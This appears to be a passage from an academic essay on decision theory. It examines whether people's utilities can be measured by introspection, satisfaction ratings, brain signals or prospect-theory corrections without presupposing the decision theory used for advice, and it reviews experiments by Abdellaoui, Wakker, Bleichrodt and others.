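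*A philosophical assessment of decision theory* instead holds that, if we could measure the goodness of outcomes independently, the utilities of someone who was cautious about goodness would rise more and more slowly as goodness increased. For example, if £50 is half as good as £100 for the woman, her utility of 0.70 for £50 is roughly the square root of its goodness, 0.5. Averaging utility can therefore lead to advice that contradicts the advice from averaging goodness, as happened with the rival figures for £50. So a person who supplies values to a decision theory has to know whether those values already take account of risk.

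### Existing independently and being known independently

Weirich's view answers the circularity objection if the objection is about meaning, because he holds that a person's values exist whether or not anyone has a decision theory. We may still need a decision theory to find out what those values are. A planet's mass does not depend on a theory of gravity, but astronomers who calculate it from a moon's orbit need one, and will get the mass wrong if the theory is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* treats utilities similarly. It suggests that when a person's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, the best explanation is usually that the expected utility representation has uncovered her real beliefs and desires. If so, her values are real, and we learn them by assuming a decision theory.

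Easwaran doesn't explain what makes one difference in value equal to another. He sets the question aside and concedes that it may eventually lead back to representation theorems. The difficulty is serious because he cannot use Ramsey's method of comparing differences by means of even bets. If indifference between such bets defines equal differences, the trade-off rule only repeats that indifference and cannot tell an agent what to prefer. The differences must have a meaning that doesn't depend on preferences about risk, perhaps from introspection or from one of the other methods of measurement that Easwaran mentions in passing.

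Beliefs are in a better position than values. Easwaran relies on an argument by James Joyce that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because they aim at the truth. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain and also to degree 0.7 that it won't. If we measure inaccuracy by adding up the squared errors, hers is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 whether or not it rains. If she believed each to degree 0.5, it would be 0.5 either way. This gives her a reason to change her beliefs that doesn't involve her preferences among gambles. Easwaran can say only that there may be similar arguments for values.

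Peterson proposed measuring the utilities of two things by asking a person to estimate how likely she is to choose each. The ratio of these probabilities is the ratio of the utilities. A critic in the online discussion tested this with an example. Suppose a woman thinks she is three times as likely to choose a photograph as $20, and equally likely to choose the photograph or $30. Then $30 has three times the utility of $20, so there should be a 1/4 chance that she would choose $20 over $30. But she is certain that she would take the $30. Another participant tried to save the method by applying it only to what she believed before she had worked out her preference. Even then, the method would need a rule linking utilities to the chances of making each choice. Such a rule is a decision theory used for prediction, so the method would still have the dependence on decision theory that Peterson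 wanted to avoid.

A theory that accepts values as given will also accept mistaken ones. A participant in the same discussion mentioned George Dantzig's attempt to calculate the best diet, which prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar a day. Most people would spot that error, but a wrong figure for the value of £50 is harder to notice. Suppose someone puts that value at 0.55 for the woman, and she still won't give up a sure £50 for less than a 70% chance of £100. Easwaran's theory implies that she is being too cautious if 0.55 is right and takes full account of her attitude to risk, but she may be making no mistake if the figure is wrong. To find out which, we would need evidence about her desires that doesn't come from her choices between gambles.

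## Can values be measured without observing choices?

An investigator could try to find out how much £50 matters to someone without asking them to choose between gambles. The person might compare the step from nothing to £50 with the step from £50 to £100, rate how satisfied they would be with each sum, or think about the money while a scanner records their brain activity. If the investigator can turn such evidence into utilities without a decision theory, then the rule linking values to evidence need not be a decision theory, and the fourth step of the circularity objection is false.

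### Comparing steps in value

Suppose a man says that £40 is halfway between nothing and £100, meaning that the step from nothing to £40 is as big an improvement as the step from £40 to £100. He also puts £18 halfway between nothing and £40, and £67 halfway between £40 and £100. If nothing has a utility of 0 and £100 has a utility of 1, then £18 has a utility of 0.25, £40 has 0.5 and £67 has 0.75. The investigator has recorded only his judgements that certain steps are equal, and assumed that equal steps are equal differences in utility. These utilities imply that he should also judge £40 to be halfway between £18 and £67. If he doesn't, no utilities fit his answers.

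Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace the idea to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who wrote in 1909 that a consumer can know which of two changes would satisfy him more. Pareto thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took them up in 1934, and Franz Alt soon worked out conditions under which they yield a utility scale. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, gave a list of eleven, of which these matter most:

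- **Ordering.** The person can say which of any two steps is larger, or that they are equal, and the answers are transitive.
- **Addition.** If the step from A to B is no larger than the step from D to E, and the step from B to C is no larger than the step from E to F, then the step from A to C is no larger than the step from D to F.
- **Midpoints.** Some outcome lies halfway between any two others.
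- **No unreachable steps.** Enough small equal steps always add up to a large one. Easwaran's person who would not give up a friend for any amount of money fails this condition.

Answers that meet all eleven conditions determine the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. Köbberling (2006), in *Strength of preference and cardinal utility*, later found simpler and more general conditions.

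When Lange revived the idea that people can compare the sizes of two improvements, the economist R. G. D. Allen objected that no act of choice could express such a comparison, so only introspection could support it. Suppes and Winet described a choice that might express one. They imagined giving a housewife a toaster and a waxer, and letting her trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which trade is the larger improvement, without involving a gamble. But the method works only if the value of each appliance to her does not depend on which others she has. It also assumes that she makes the trade that improves her position more, which is a decision theory, although a much weaker one than expected utility theory.

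Baccelli and Mongin argue that Ramsey's even bets do not measure differences in strength of preference, because comparing gaps in utility this way only rearranges the expected utility formula. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between gambles, not how strongly a person prefers one prize to another. Without further axioms, the gaps in utility reflect the person's attitude to risk.

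Baccelli and Mongin point out that ratios can represent comparisons of steps as well as differences can. Instead of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, we could give the man's five sums the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and call two steps equal when they multiply the value by the same factor. His answers fit both sets of numbers, but the choice that expected utility theory recommends can depend on which set we average. On the first scale, an even chance of £100 or nothing is worth 0.5, the same as £40. On the second, it is worth 8.5, more than a sure £67, which is worth 8. To use his judgements in decisions about risk, an adviser needs some reason to average the first set of numbers rather than the second.

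### Introspection and choice in the same people

One possible reason is that the first set matches the utilities people reveal when they choose between gambles. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) looked for such a match in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*. They recruited 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, France, paid each 150 francs (about $25), and interviewed them individually at a computer. They excluded three students who gave erratic answers.

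The first task used gambles. A student compared a one-in-three chance of 5,000 francs, otherwise 2,000, with a one-in-three chance of a larger sum, otherwise 1,000. The experimenters varied the larger sum until the student was indifferent, which happened at 8,048 francs on average. The student's own answer then replaced the 5,000 francs in the next question, and so on until there were six sums. If v is the weight the student gives to a one-in-three chance, the first answer means that

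v × [u(first sum) − u(5,000)] = (1 − v) × [u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

The right-hand side is the same in every question, so each new sum is the same distance in utility above the one before, whatever v is. The method is therefore valid both under expected utility theory, where v is 1/3, and under Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, which includes probability weighting.

The second task had no gambles. The student saw two changes in an amount of money, such as from 5,000 to 6,800 francs and from 6,800 to 14,800, and said which was more important. The experimenters started with the student's own first step in the gambling task, found the sum that made the next step equally important, and repeated this until they had five further sums.

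| Utility | Average sum from gambles (francs) | Average sum from introspection (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 (carried over) |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

By both methods, extra money was worth less as the sums grew. None of the five differences between the columns was statistically significant (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211), but the introspective average was higher every time, by about 12% at the top. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students gave too much weight to the two sums they started from. This would stretch the scale but hardly change the shape of the curve, and the curves fitted to the two sets of answers did not differ significantly.

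The students might have used the same mental shortcut in both tasks. So 34 of them also stated what certain sum was as good as a gamble between 5,000 francs and the top sum from the first task. When the chance of the top sum was one in three, their answers averaged 10,011 francs. That amount should have a utility of 1/3, and it did not differ significantly from the amount the first task gave for that utility (p = 0.146). The utility curves from gambles, introspection and this third method did not differ significantly either (F(2, 66) = 0.54, p = 0.58).

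With a two-in-three chance, the answers averaged 13,329 francs. Expected utility theory gives this sum a utility of 2/3, but in the first task it took about 18,000 francs to reach that level, a significant difference (p < 0.001). When the experimenters added this fourth curve to the comparison, the curves differed significantly, with F(3, 99) = 6.39 and p = 0.001. They then applied prospect theory, using earlier findings that people give a two-in-three chance a weight of about 0.51 on average, and a one-in-three chance a weight close to 1/3. With these weights, 13,329 francs should have a utility of 0.51. In the first task, about 14,500 francs had that utility, which was not significantly different from 13,329 (p = 0.244). After this correction, the four curves no longer differed significantly, with F(3, 99) = 0.63 and p = 0.6.

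### Is the agreement independent evidence?

Introspection agreed with the first and third methods under both expected utility theory and the theory the experimenters replaced it with. Only its agreement with the fourth method depended on the replacement. The evidence against expected utility theory was the conflict between different gambles, which would have been there even if nobody had asked the students to introspect. The weight of 0.51 came from other people's experiments and was not adjusted to fit these answers.

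The two tasks are less independent in other ways, too. The introspective task took its first step from the gambling task. Abdellaoui and colleagues also think the gambling task may have worked by appealing to strength of preference. To decide whether a higher prize makes up for getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000, a student may ask how much better the higher prize is, which is nearly the introspective question. If so, the match between the two sets of answers is less surprising. The third method is a better test because its questions look quite different.

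Failing to find a difference also does not show that there is none. The results hold for group averages, and analyses of individual students found nothing significant. The gambles were hypothetical, and the correction gave every student the same weights. The working-paper version, *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2005), mentions two additional methods that the published paper leaves out. One led to the same conclusion as the rest. The other asked students which chance of a smaller prize was as good as a 75% chance of the top sum. Its results partly disagreed with the others under expected utility theory, and disagreed more under prospect theory. The working paper attributes this to a known bias in questions that ask for probabilities, and reports that the data from both additional methods were noisier.

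So the experiment moderately supports the idea that people's judgements of strength and their choices reflect the same values, at least on average and for money. It does not favour prospect theory over Buchak's theory, which would reconcile the curves equally well with r(1/3) = 1/3 and r(2/3) = 0.51.

### Risk and time

If people have a single utility for money, it should also apply to decisions that involve no risk. *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) compared choices about risk with choices about when to receive money. The experiment used only choices, but it tested whether there is a single quantity that people could report by introspection.

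In Rotterdam, the researchers analysed the answers of 65 students to hypothetical questions with sums of up to €1,000. They used some questions to find the certain sum that a student considered as good as a gamble with an even chance of either of two prizes. They used others to find the sum today that was as good as two payments, such as €100 today and €400 in a year. To derive utilities, they assumed prospect theory for the gambles. For the payments, they assumed that people add the utility of the money today to a fixed fraction of the utility of the later money. In Paris, 50 students answered similar questions with sums of up to €200, a one-in-four chance and a delay of six months. Each student had a one-in-20 chance of playing out one of the questions about gains for real money.

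Utility under risk differed from utility over time. In Paris, on a scale where €0 has utility 0 and €200 has utility 1, the estimated utility of €100 was about 0.69 under risk and 0.49 over time. In Rotterdam, the utility of half the largest prize was about 0.61 under risk and 0.50 over time. Students whose utility curved more sharply under risk were no more likely to have a sharply curved utility over time. The correlations for gains were 0.14 in Rotterdam and −0.04 in Paris, neither significant.

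Probability weighting can't explain the difference, because the researchers had already accounted for it. They conclude that utility depends on context, and suggest using one utility function for choices involving risk and another for choices over time. If they are right, an adviser who asks how much €100 matters to a student needs to know what kind of decision the answer will be used for.

Someone who believes in a single utility can reply that one of the measuring theories is wrong, and the Paris results give this reply some support. Both theories, as the researchers applied them, implied that the extra weight a student gives to losses should stay the same across questions, but it changed with the chance of winning and with whether the gain or the loss came first. Some students might also have just added up the two payments, which would make utility over time look proportional to money.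 The researchers left out students whose answers fitted that strategy, and the difference between the two utility curves remained. The experiment didn't include an introspective measure, which could have shown which curve, if either, matched the students' own sense of what the money was worth.

### Ratings of satisfaction

Surveys often ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Treating these ratings as utilities requires several assumptions, even though collecting them seems to require no theory because people report the numbers directly. *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* lists conditions for comparing ratings as quantities. For example, the satisfaction people feel must come in units, each point on the scale must stand for the same change in satisfaction, and people must use the scale in the same way over time. Using the ratings in a decision theory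 also requires that satisfaction be what the person values. Someone who looks after a sick parent may rate their life lower as a result and still not want to stop.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur tested whether people space the points on a life-rating scale equally. In April 2026 they surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States. After rating their lives, respondents moved sliders along a line to show how far apart they had imagined the numbers. The sliders started in random positions so the layout would not suggest equal spacing. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (equal spacing) to 1 (a single step takes up the whole scale). Among the 883 respondents who passed checks of attention and understanding, the average score was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187).

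Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but it can change a decision. Suppose a woman rates her present life 6 and expects that moving abroad would make it an 8 or a 3, with equal probability. The average is 5.5, so she should stay. Now suppose each step below 5 on her scale is half the average size and each step above 5 is one and a half times the average. This pattern scores 0.167, slightly less than the survey's average. Her present life is then worth 4 units out of 10, while moving is worth 7 or 1.5, an average of 4.25, so she should go.

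Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates, and asked how uneven the steps on the wellbeing scale would have to be to reverse each estimate. Around 25% of the results could change sign with a plausible amount of unevenness, and about 60% could if the numbers on the scale carried no information except their order. Estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment were much more fragile than the finding that unemployment is bad for people, and expected utility theory depends on relative sizes like those estimates.

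To check the spacing without relying on sliders, Kaiser and Lepinteur also had people rate their own height from 0 to 10 and then state it in ordinary units. The resulting scores were about 0.14. Anyone can measure height with a ruler, but the check works only if people use a height scale the way they use a satisfaction scale. Checks that use only subjective reports are less persuasive. *A Happy Probability* (2024) discusses an earlier study that defended equal spacing by comparing life satisfaction with mental health scores, and remarks that using one subjective scale to assess another "would not convince a sceptic".

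### Signals from the body and brain

Physiological signals don't require people to describe their feelings. One proposal, from the nineteenth century, is to count just noticeable differences. An investigator finds the smallest improvement a person can detect, then the smallest detectable improvement on that, and so on, and uses the number of steps between two outcomes as the difference in their utility. This assumes that every barely noticeable step is worth the same, but a person may be able to tell apart many shades of paint that matter very little to them.

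Response times are easier to record. As Kaiser and Lepinteur explain, Liu and Netzer proposed using them to learn more from surveys, because people tend to answer faster when their state is further from the boundary between two answers. If a man takes a long time to decide whether he is satisfied, he is probably near the boundary. An investigator who wants to turn seconds into amounts of satisfaction has to assume that answers speed up with distance in a regular way, and that the man wasn't just distracted.

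Brain scanners commonly record changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nerve cells. Researchers can use the size of the response in a brain region to measure how much a person values what they are looking at. But a strong response might reflect surprise or attention. To show that a region responds to value, researchers usually look for activity that rises and falls with people's choices or ratings, so the measurement depends on the theory used to infer value from those choices or ratings. Even if activity always rises with value, equal increases in activity might not represent equal increases in value. Kaiser and Lepinteur found the same difficulty with satisfaction scales.

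### A theory of reports in place of a theory of choice

An investigator who uses any of these methods needs a theory of how people's reports or bodies respond to what they value, and has to test it. An obvious test is to compare reports with choices, but the results can be hard to interpret. In the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found, people tended to choose the safer of two gambles more often than they put a higher value on it. Many researchers have inferred that the choices, the valuations or both fail to measure preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that the two frequencies can differ even if preferences are stable. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the safer gamble but makes larger random errors when she values gambles than when she chooses between them. She might choose the safer gamble 80% of the time but value it more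 highly only 60% of the time. To tell whether the choices and valuations really conflict, an investigator needs a model of how people make both.

A critic of the circularity objection can accept the assumption that equally large steps are equal differences in value. It may be wrong, but it doesn't say which option anyone will or should choose, so it isn't a decision theory. It can even help us choose between decision theories. Suppose the woman who finds £50 as good as a 70% chance of £100 says that the step from nothing to £50 is about as big as the step from £50 to £100. Then the utility of £50 is close to 0.5. This counts against the expected utility reading of 0.70 and in favour of the other two, 0.53 and 0.49, although introspection is surely too rough to tell those two apart. A defender of expected utility theory could still fit her answer by counting the risk itself as part of the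 outcome, as Weirich does, but would then be accepting that her values are measured by something other than her gambles.

The objector can respond that answering a question is also a choice. People may want to finish quickly, please the interviewer or seem consistent, so interpreting what they say requires a theory of why they say it. Kaiser and Lepinteur faced this problem in their own survey, because moving the sliders takes effort and some respondents might have stopped before reaching the positions they had in mind. To correct for this, they assumed that each respondent weighed the benefit of an accurate answer against the effort of giving it, which is a small decision theory. The average score for uneven spacing was 0.174 with the correction and would have been 0.149 without it. In this case, at least, a measurement that used no decision theory would have given a similar score.

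## Can one theory measure values and another give advice?

Economists who advise on medical or financial decisions usually treat expected utility theory as the standard for choosing well. Many of them also think prospect theory better describes how people actually choose. An adviser could therefore measure a person's utilities with prospect theory and then use them in expected utility theory to make a recommendation. If this works, measurement and advice don't have to rely on the same "strongest" theory, and the fifth step of the circularity objection is much weaker.

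Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, gave this proposal a precise form. Analysts had traditionally assumed expected utility theory twice, once to calculate the best decision and once to infer utilities from people's answers. The second assumption is a claim about how people choose. It is often false, and the resulting errors can be large. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite an earlier study in which the utilities inferred with expected utility theory for the same health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80, depending on how the investigators asked about it.

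### Correcting an answer

An investigator can find the point at which a subject is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble by varying either the chance of winning the gamble (a probability-equivalence question) or the sure outcome (a certainty-equivalence question). Under expected utility theory, both should give the same utilities. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested this in four experiments by asking each subject one kind of question and later a related question of the other kind. The probability questions produced systematically higher utilities.

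Probability weighting alone can't explain the gap. Suppose we vary the sure sum, and the woman in the earlier examples says that £50 is as good as a 70% chance of £100. If we fix the £50 and ask her what chance of £100 would be just as good, she should say 70% again, however she weights chances. So a correction that only adjusts for weighting, like the one suggested in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-Dependent Model for Risky Choices* (1995), leaves the answers to the two kinds of question in conflict.

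Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker added loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. They assumed that people use something fixed in the question as their reference point. In a probability question about £50, the £50 stays fixed, so the woman sees winning £100 as a gain and getting nothing as a loss. In a certainty question, the sure sum keeps changing, so she compares every outcome with the gamble's worst one instead.

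The correction for a probability question follows from this assumption. Let £0 have utility 0, £100 utility 1 and £50 utility u. Prospect theory starts from the reference point, adds the weighted gain and subtracts the weighted loss, so a chance p of £100 is worth

u + w⁺(p)(1 − u) − λw⁻(1 − p)u.

Here w⁺ is the weight for the chance of a gain, w⁻ is the weight for the chance of a loss, and λ is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain. The woman is indifferent when this equals u, the value of keeping the £50. The gain and the loss must then cancel out, so

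w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λw⁻(1 − p)u,

and therefore

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25, and their weighting curve has γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these figures, a 70% chance of a gain counts as 0.534 and a 30% chance of a loss as 0.328. If the woman gave her answer of 70% to a probability question, then

u(£50) = 0.534 / (0.534 + 2.25 × 0.328) = 0.42.

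Expected utility theory gave 0.70. The earlier figure of 0.53 came from the same weighting curve, but that calculation used a payoff of zero as the reference point and so left out loss aversion.

For a certainty question, the corrected utility is w⁺(p). Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.42, so when the investigator varies the sure sum, the woman should say that £50 is as good as a 50% chance of £100. An analyst who assumes expected utility theory would record a utility of 0.50 from this question and 0.70 from the other, while the corrected formulas give 0.42 for both.

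Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested this with questions about length of life. They analysed data from 48 people, who each answered five certainty questions, with chances from 10% to 90%, and five probability questions. Some people answered the certainty questions first, and others started with the probability questions. The two methods gave systematically different utilities before correction but not after it. This is better evidence than a good fit usually provides, because the correction's parameters came from other people's choices about money.

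Still, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker called their estimates of the biases speculative. They offered the correction for cases where an analyst cannot work through the inconsistencies with the person.

### Making the weights cancel

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced a way to measure utilities without estimating anyone's probability weights. Abdellaoui and colleagues later used this "trade-off method" for the gambling task with French students described earlier.

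In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, subjects imagined having symptoms that could come from either of two diseases and having to choose an operation before anyone could tell which. The common operation would give them 5 more years of life with the first disease and 6 with the second. The new one would give them 2 more years with the first and Y with the second. Each subject stated the Y that made the two operations equally good.

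Suppose a man says 11. The experimenters then replace the 6 years in the common operation with 11 and ask again, and this time he says 17. Let s be the weight he gives to having the second disease and t the weight he gives to having the first. The weights cancel as they did for the French students, because his two answers together mean that

s[u(11) − u(6)] = t[u(5) − u(2)] = s[u(17) − u(11)].

The steps from 6 to 11 years and from 11 to 17 are therefore equal in utility for any t and any s above zero. Nobody has to know how likely the diseases are. Wakker and Deneffe told their subjects only that about 66% of older patients with these symptoms had the first disease, and that the figure was probably lower for young people.

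The weights must stay the same from one question to the next. In theories where an outcome's weight depends on whether it is the better or worse one, the second disease must therefore have the better outcome in every gamble, as it does here. Prospect theory also requires the outcomes to be all gains or all losses. If the man sees anything less than 11 years as a loss, the weights may not cancel.

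Under these conditions, the method is valid for expected utility theory, prospect theory and Buchak's theory. An investigator can therefore measure utilities without first deciding which of the three is right. This answers the objection better than the correction formula does, because the measurement relies only on structure the three theories share.

Wakker and Deneffe analyzed the answers of 41 of their 54 subjects. Setting the utility of 6 years at 0, they found that the average answers corresponded to utilities of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1 for 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Twenty subjects also answered probability questions on the same scale. The last column below shows the result of applying the correction formula, with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, to these subjects' average answers.

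| Years of life | Trade-off method | Probability question, expected utility | Probability question, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 17.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 23.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The correction brings the first two utilities much closer to those from the trade-off method. The third was too high and is now too low by about the same amount. We can't conclude much more from averages of 20 people.

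A second experiment, about money, shows how the method can change our view of what people value. Subjects were more cautious about years of life than about money. Under expected utility theory, this would mean that extra years lose value faster than extra money does. But the trade-off method gave utility curves of similar shape for both, so Wakker and Deneffe attributed the extra caution to larger departures from expected utility theory.

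The method has practical drawbacks. People must compare two gambles, which is harder than comparing a gamble with a sure thing, and an early mistake affects every later answer because each answer becomes part of the next question. Wakker and Deneffe also had to exclude four people because no number of extra years would have made them indifferent in the last question. An investigator can check the results by replacing the 2 and 5 years with another pair and seeing whether the same steps are still equal.

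### Five measurements of one health state

The 2007 study by Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the correction on a wider range of questions. They paid 65 economics students in Murcia, Spain, to attend five sessions at least a week apart, each with a different kind of question. The students valued two states of health. In the milder one, they would have some trouble walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety, but could still work or study, which they could not do in the worse one.

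The table shows the median answers about living for 38 years in the milder state. In every gamble, the alternative to the prize is immediate death. The utilities are calculated from these medians, with death at 0 and full health at 1. The first two columns of utilities assume that each extra year is worth the same. The last column uses the median parameters that Bleichrodt and colleagues fitted to the students' answers, including a curved utility for length of life.

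| What the student stated | Median answer | Expected utility | Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | Prospect theory, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 38 healthy years as good as 38 years in the state | 72% | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Years in the state as good as that same chance of 38 healthy years | 42 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Healthy years that make that same chance as good as 38 years in the state | 46 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
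| Chance of 38 healthy years as good as a 35% chance of 38 years in the state | 17% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Healthy years, at a 35% chance, as good as a 35% chance of 38 years in the state | 18 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Under expected utility theory, the utility of the same state ranges from 0.47 to 0.87. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, the fourth question gives 0.70, while the other four figures lie between 0.44 and 0.53. The students mostly answered the fourth question with chances between 10% and 20%, which Tversky and Kahneman's curve overweights. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that these students overweighted them very little. The parameters also overcorrected the first question, which then gave a lower utility than the certainty question. In 2001, the same parameters had removed the gap between these two methods.

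The fitted parameters left the fewest significant differences between methods. The study made 60 comparisons between pairs of methods, across two health states and three lengths of life. The methods differed significantly in 44 of them under expected utility theory with every year worth the same, in 33 under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, and in 15 with the fitted parameters. But the fitted version had more freedom to match the answers, and it still didn't match all of them.

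Neither theory can explain the typical answer to the third question. A student who says that a 72% chance of 38 healthy years is as good as 38 years in the milder state should answer 38 when asked how many healthy years, at a 72% chance, would be as good as those years in the milder state. The median answer was 46. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to whichever quantity they are asked to state, years or chances. Correcting for probability weighting and loss aversion does not remove this error.

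The last two questions, which offer no certain outcome, gave similar utilities under expected utility theory when every year of life counted equally. A simpler solution might therefore be to ask only questions of this kind and use expected utility theory throughout. Bleichrodt and colleagues declined to recommend this on that evidence alone. The agreement may have depended on these students' unusually accurate treatment of small probabilities, and it disappeared when the researchers fitted a curved utility for length of life.

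### Whose parameters, and which theory?

A correction based on average parameters can be badly wrong for an individual. In the Murcia study, the middle half of the students' estimates of λ spanned about 1.5. If we keep Tversky and Kahneman's weights but raise λ from 1.5 to 3, the utility of £50 implied by the woman's answer of 70% falls from 0.52 to 0.35. Even so, prospect theory with the group's median parameters described more students than any alternative Bleichrodt and colleagues tested, including expected utility theory. For individual clients, they recommend using several methods at once.

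The averages are also uncertain. Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn (2020), in *All at Once!*, reanalysed Tversky and Kahneman's data with a different method and confirmed loss aversion but found less probability weighting. The Murcia students showed less of both. With the parameters fitted to the students' answers to questions about 24 years in the milder state, the woman's £50 would be worth 0.49 instead of 0.42.

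An investigator must also choose a descriptive theory. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), the working-paper version of the Murcia study, reports results for several alternatives to prospect theory. One is Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that would disappoint them. Another uses one utility function when both options are risky and a different one when either is certain. None did as well as prospect theory with fitted parameters, but the theories led to very different estimates of how the students valued length of life.

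For the milder state and 38 years, the fitted curves imply that the first quarter of a healthy lifespan is worth this much of the whole:

| Measuring theory | Share of the total value |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 51% |
| Prospect theory | 41% |
| Separate utilities for certainty and risk | 28% |
| Disappointment aversion | 20% |

So choosing a separate measuring theory doesn't remove the dependence that the circularity objection describes, but it does allow experiments to guide the choice, since the measuring theory only has to describe people accurately. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that this guidance is limited because there is no gold standard for utility. Agreement among several methods under one theory suggests that the theory is closer to people's true preferences, but does not prove it.

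### Is caution a bias?

Suppose the investigator has measured the woman correctly. Her utility for £50 is 0.42, she weights chances by Tversky and Kahneman's curve, and she minds losses 2.25 times as much as equal gains. An adviser who follows Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker puts the 0.42 into expected utility theory and recommends the gamble whenever the chance of £100 is above 42%.

The adviser has a good case for recommending the gamble when the chance of winning is 60%. The woman demands a 70% chance if the investigator fixes the £50 and varies the chance, but only 50% if the investigator varies the sure sum. Her answers therefore conflict at 60%, and she has to give up one of them whichever theory of rationality she accepts. At 45%, both answers imply that she would rather have the £50. The adviser still recommends the gamble, on the grounds that her weighting of chances is a mistake.

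Prospect theory describes the woman with a utility function, weighting curves and a figure for loss aversion, but it doesn't classify any of these as mistakes. The adviser has to decide which are her values and which are biases. Advice based on expected utility theory treats the weights as biases, because that theory has no place for them. The advising theory therefore helps determine what counts as her values, even though another theory was used to measure them.

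Buchak, by contrast, allows rational people to weight chances. If the woman's r is the same as her weighting curve for gains, an adviser who accepts Buchak's theory would ignore her loss aversion but keep the weights. The gamble is then worth taking only if the chance is above 50%. Both advisers accept that £50 has a utility of 0.42, but they give opposite advice when the chance is 45%.

Buchak's followers have their own reason to measure with one theory and advise with another. As a description of how people choose, her formula amounts to probability weighting without loss aversion. The 2005 working paper tested a theory of this form and found significant differences between methods in 40 of the 60 comparisons, so the theory did hardly better than expected utility theory. Someone advising with Buchak's theory would therefore still need to correct people's answers for loss aversion before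 using them.

Loss aversion may not always be a mistake either. The woman's reference point depends on how the investigator asks the question, which is a poor reason to turn down a gamble. But if she would hate to end up with nothing after turning down a sure £50, as in the earlier example, correcting for it would remove something she cares about.

These questions matter more when the gamble is an operation. A patient who gives the median answer in Murcia considers 38 years in the milder state as good as a 72% chance of 38 healthy years. Suppose surgery offers a 60% chance of those healthy years and a 40% chance of immediate death. Expected utility theory advises against surgery if the milder state has a utility of 0.72, but recommends it at the corrected utility of 0.44, although the patient has said that 60% is not enough. To act on the corrected utility, the doctor would need a good reason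 to think that the patient's reluctance to risk death was a bias.

### Preference purification

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden turned this worry into a general criticism in 2016. They use "preference purification" to mean treating departures from standard theory as errors and working out what people would have preferred without those errors. In their view, economists who do this think of a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and try to remove the shell and satisfy the agent's preferences.

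They argue that psychology gives us no reason to believe in this inner agent. Suppose someone in a cafeteria picks whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. She need not have made a reasoning error. Her desires may simply vary with the display, in which case there is no hidden preference between cake and fruit to recover. Similarly, the woman's 0.42 may be only a number that helps a formula fit her answers. The corrected methods' agreement is some evidence against this, but it was incomplete in Murcia, and a formula can fit well without describing anything the woman would recognise as her values.

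Behavioural welfare economists, who study how to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent, do not all rely on purification. Bernheim and Rangel proposed a rule that uses choices without looking for a utility function behind them. One option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If the two kinds of question are the only ways to present the woman's choice, £50 is better than any chance of £100 below 50%, and any chance above 70% is better than £50. The rule does not rank £50 against chances between 50% and 70%.

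At 45%, then, Bernheim and Rangel's rule supports the woman against the adviser who uses expected utility theory. But it gives no guidance when her answers conflict, which is when she most needs help. Bernheim and Rangel would allow an analyst to narrow this gap by discarding choices in which she misunderstood her options. The analyst would need independent evidence of the misunderstanding, however, and a departure from expected utility theory is not enough.

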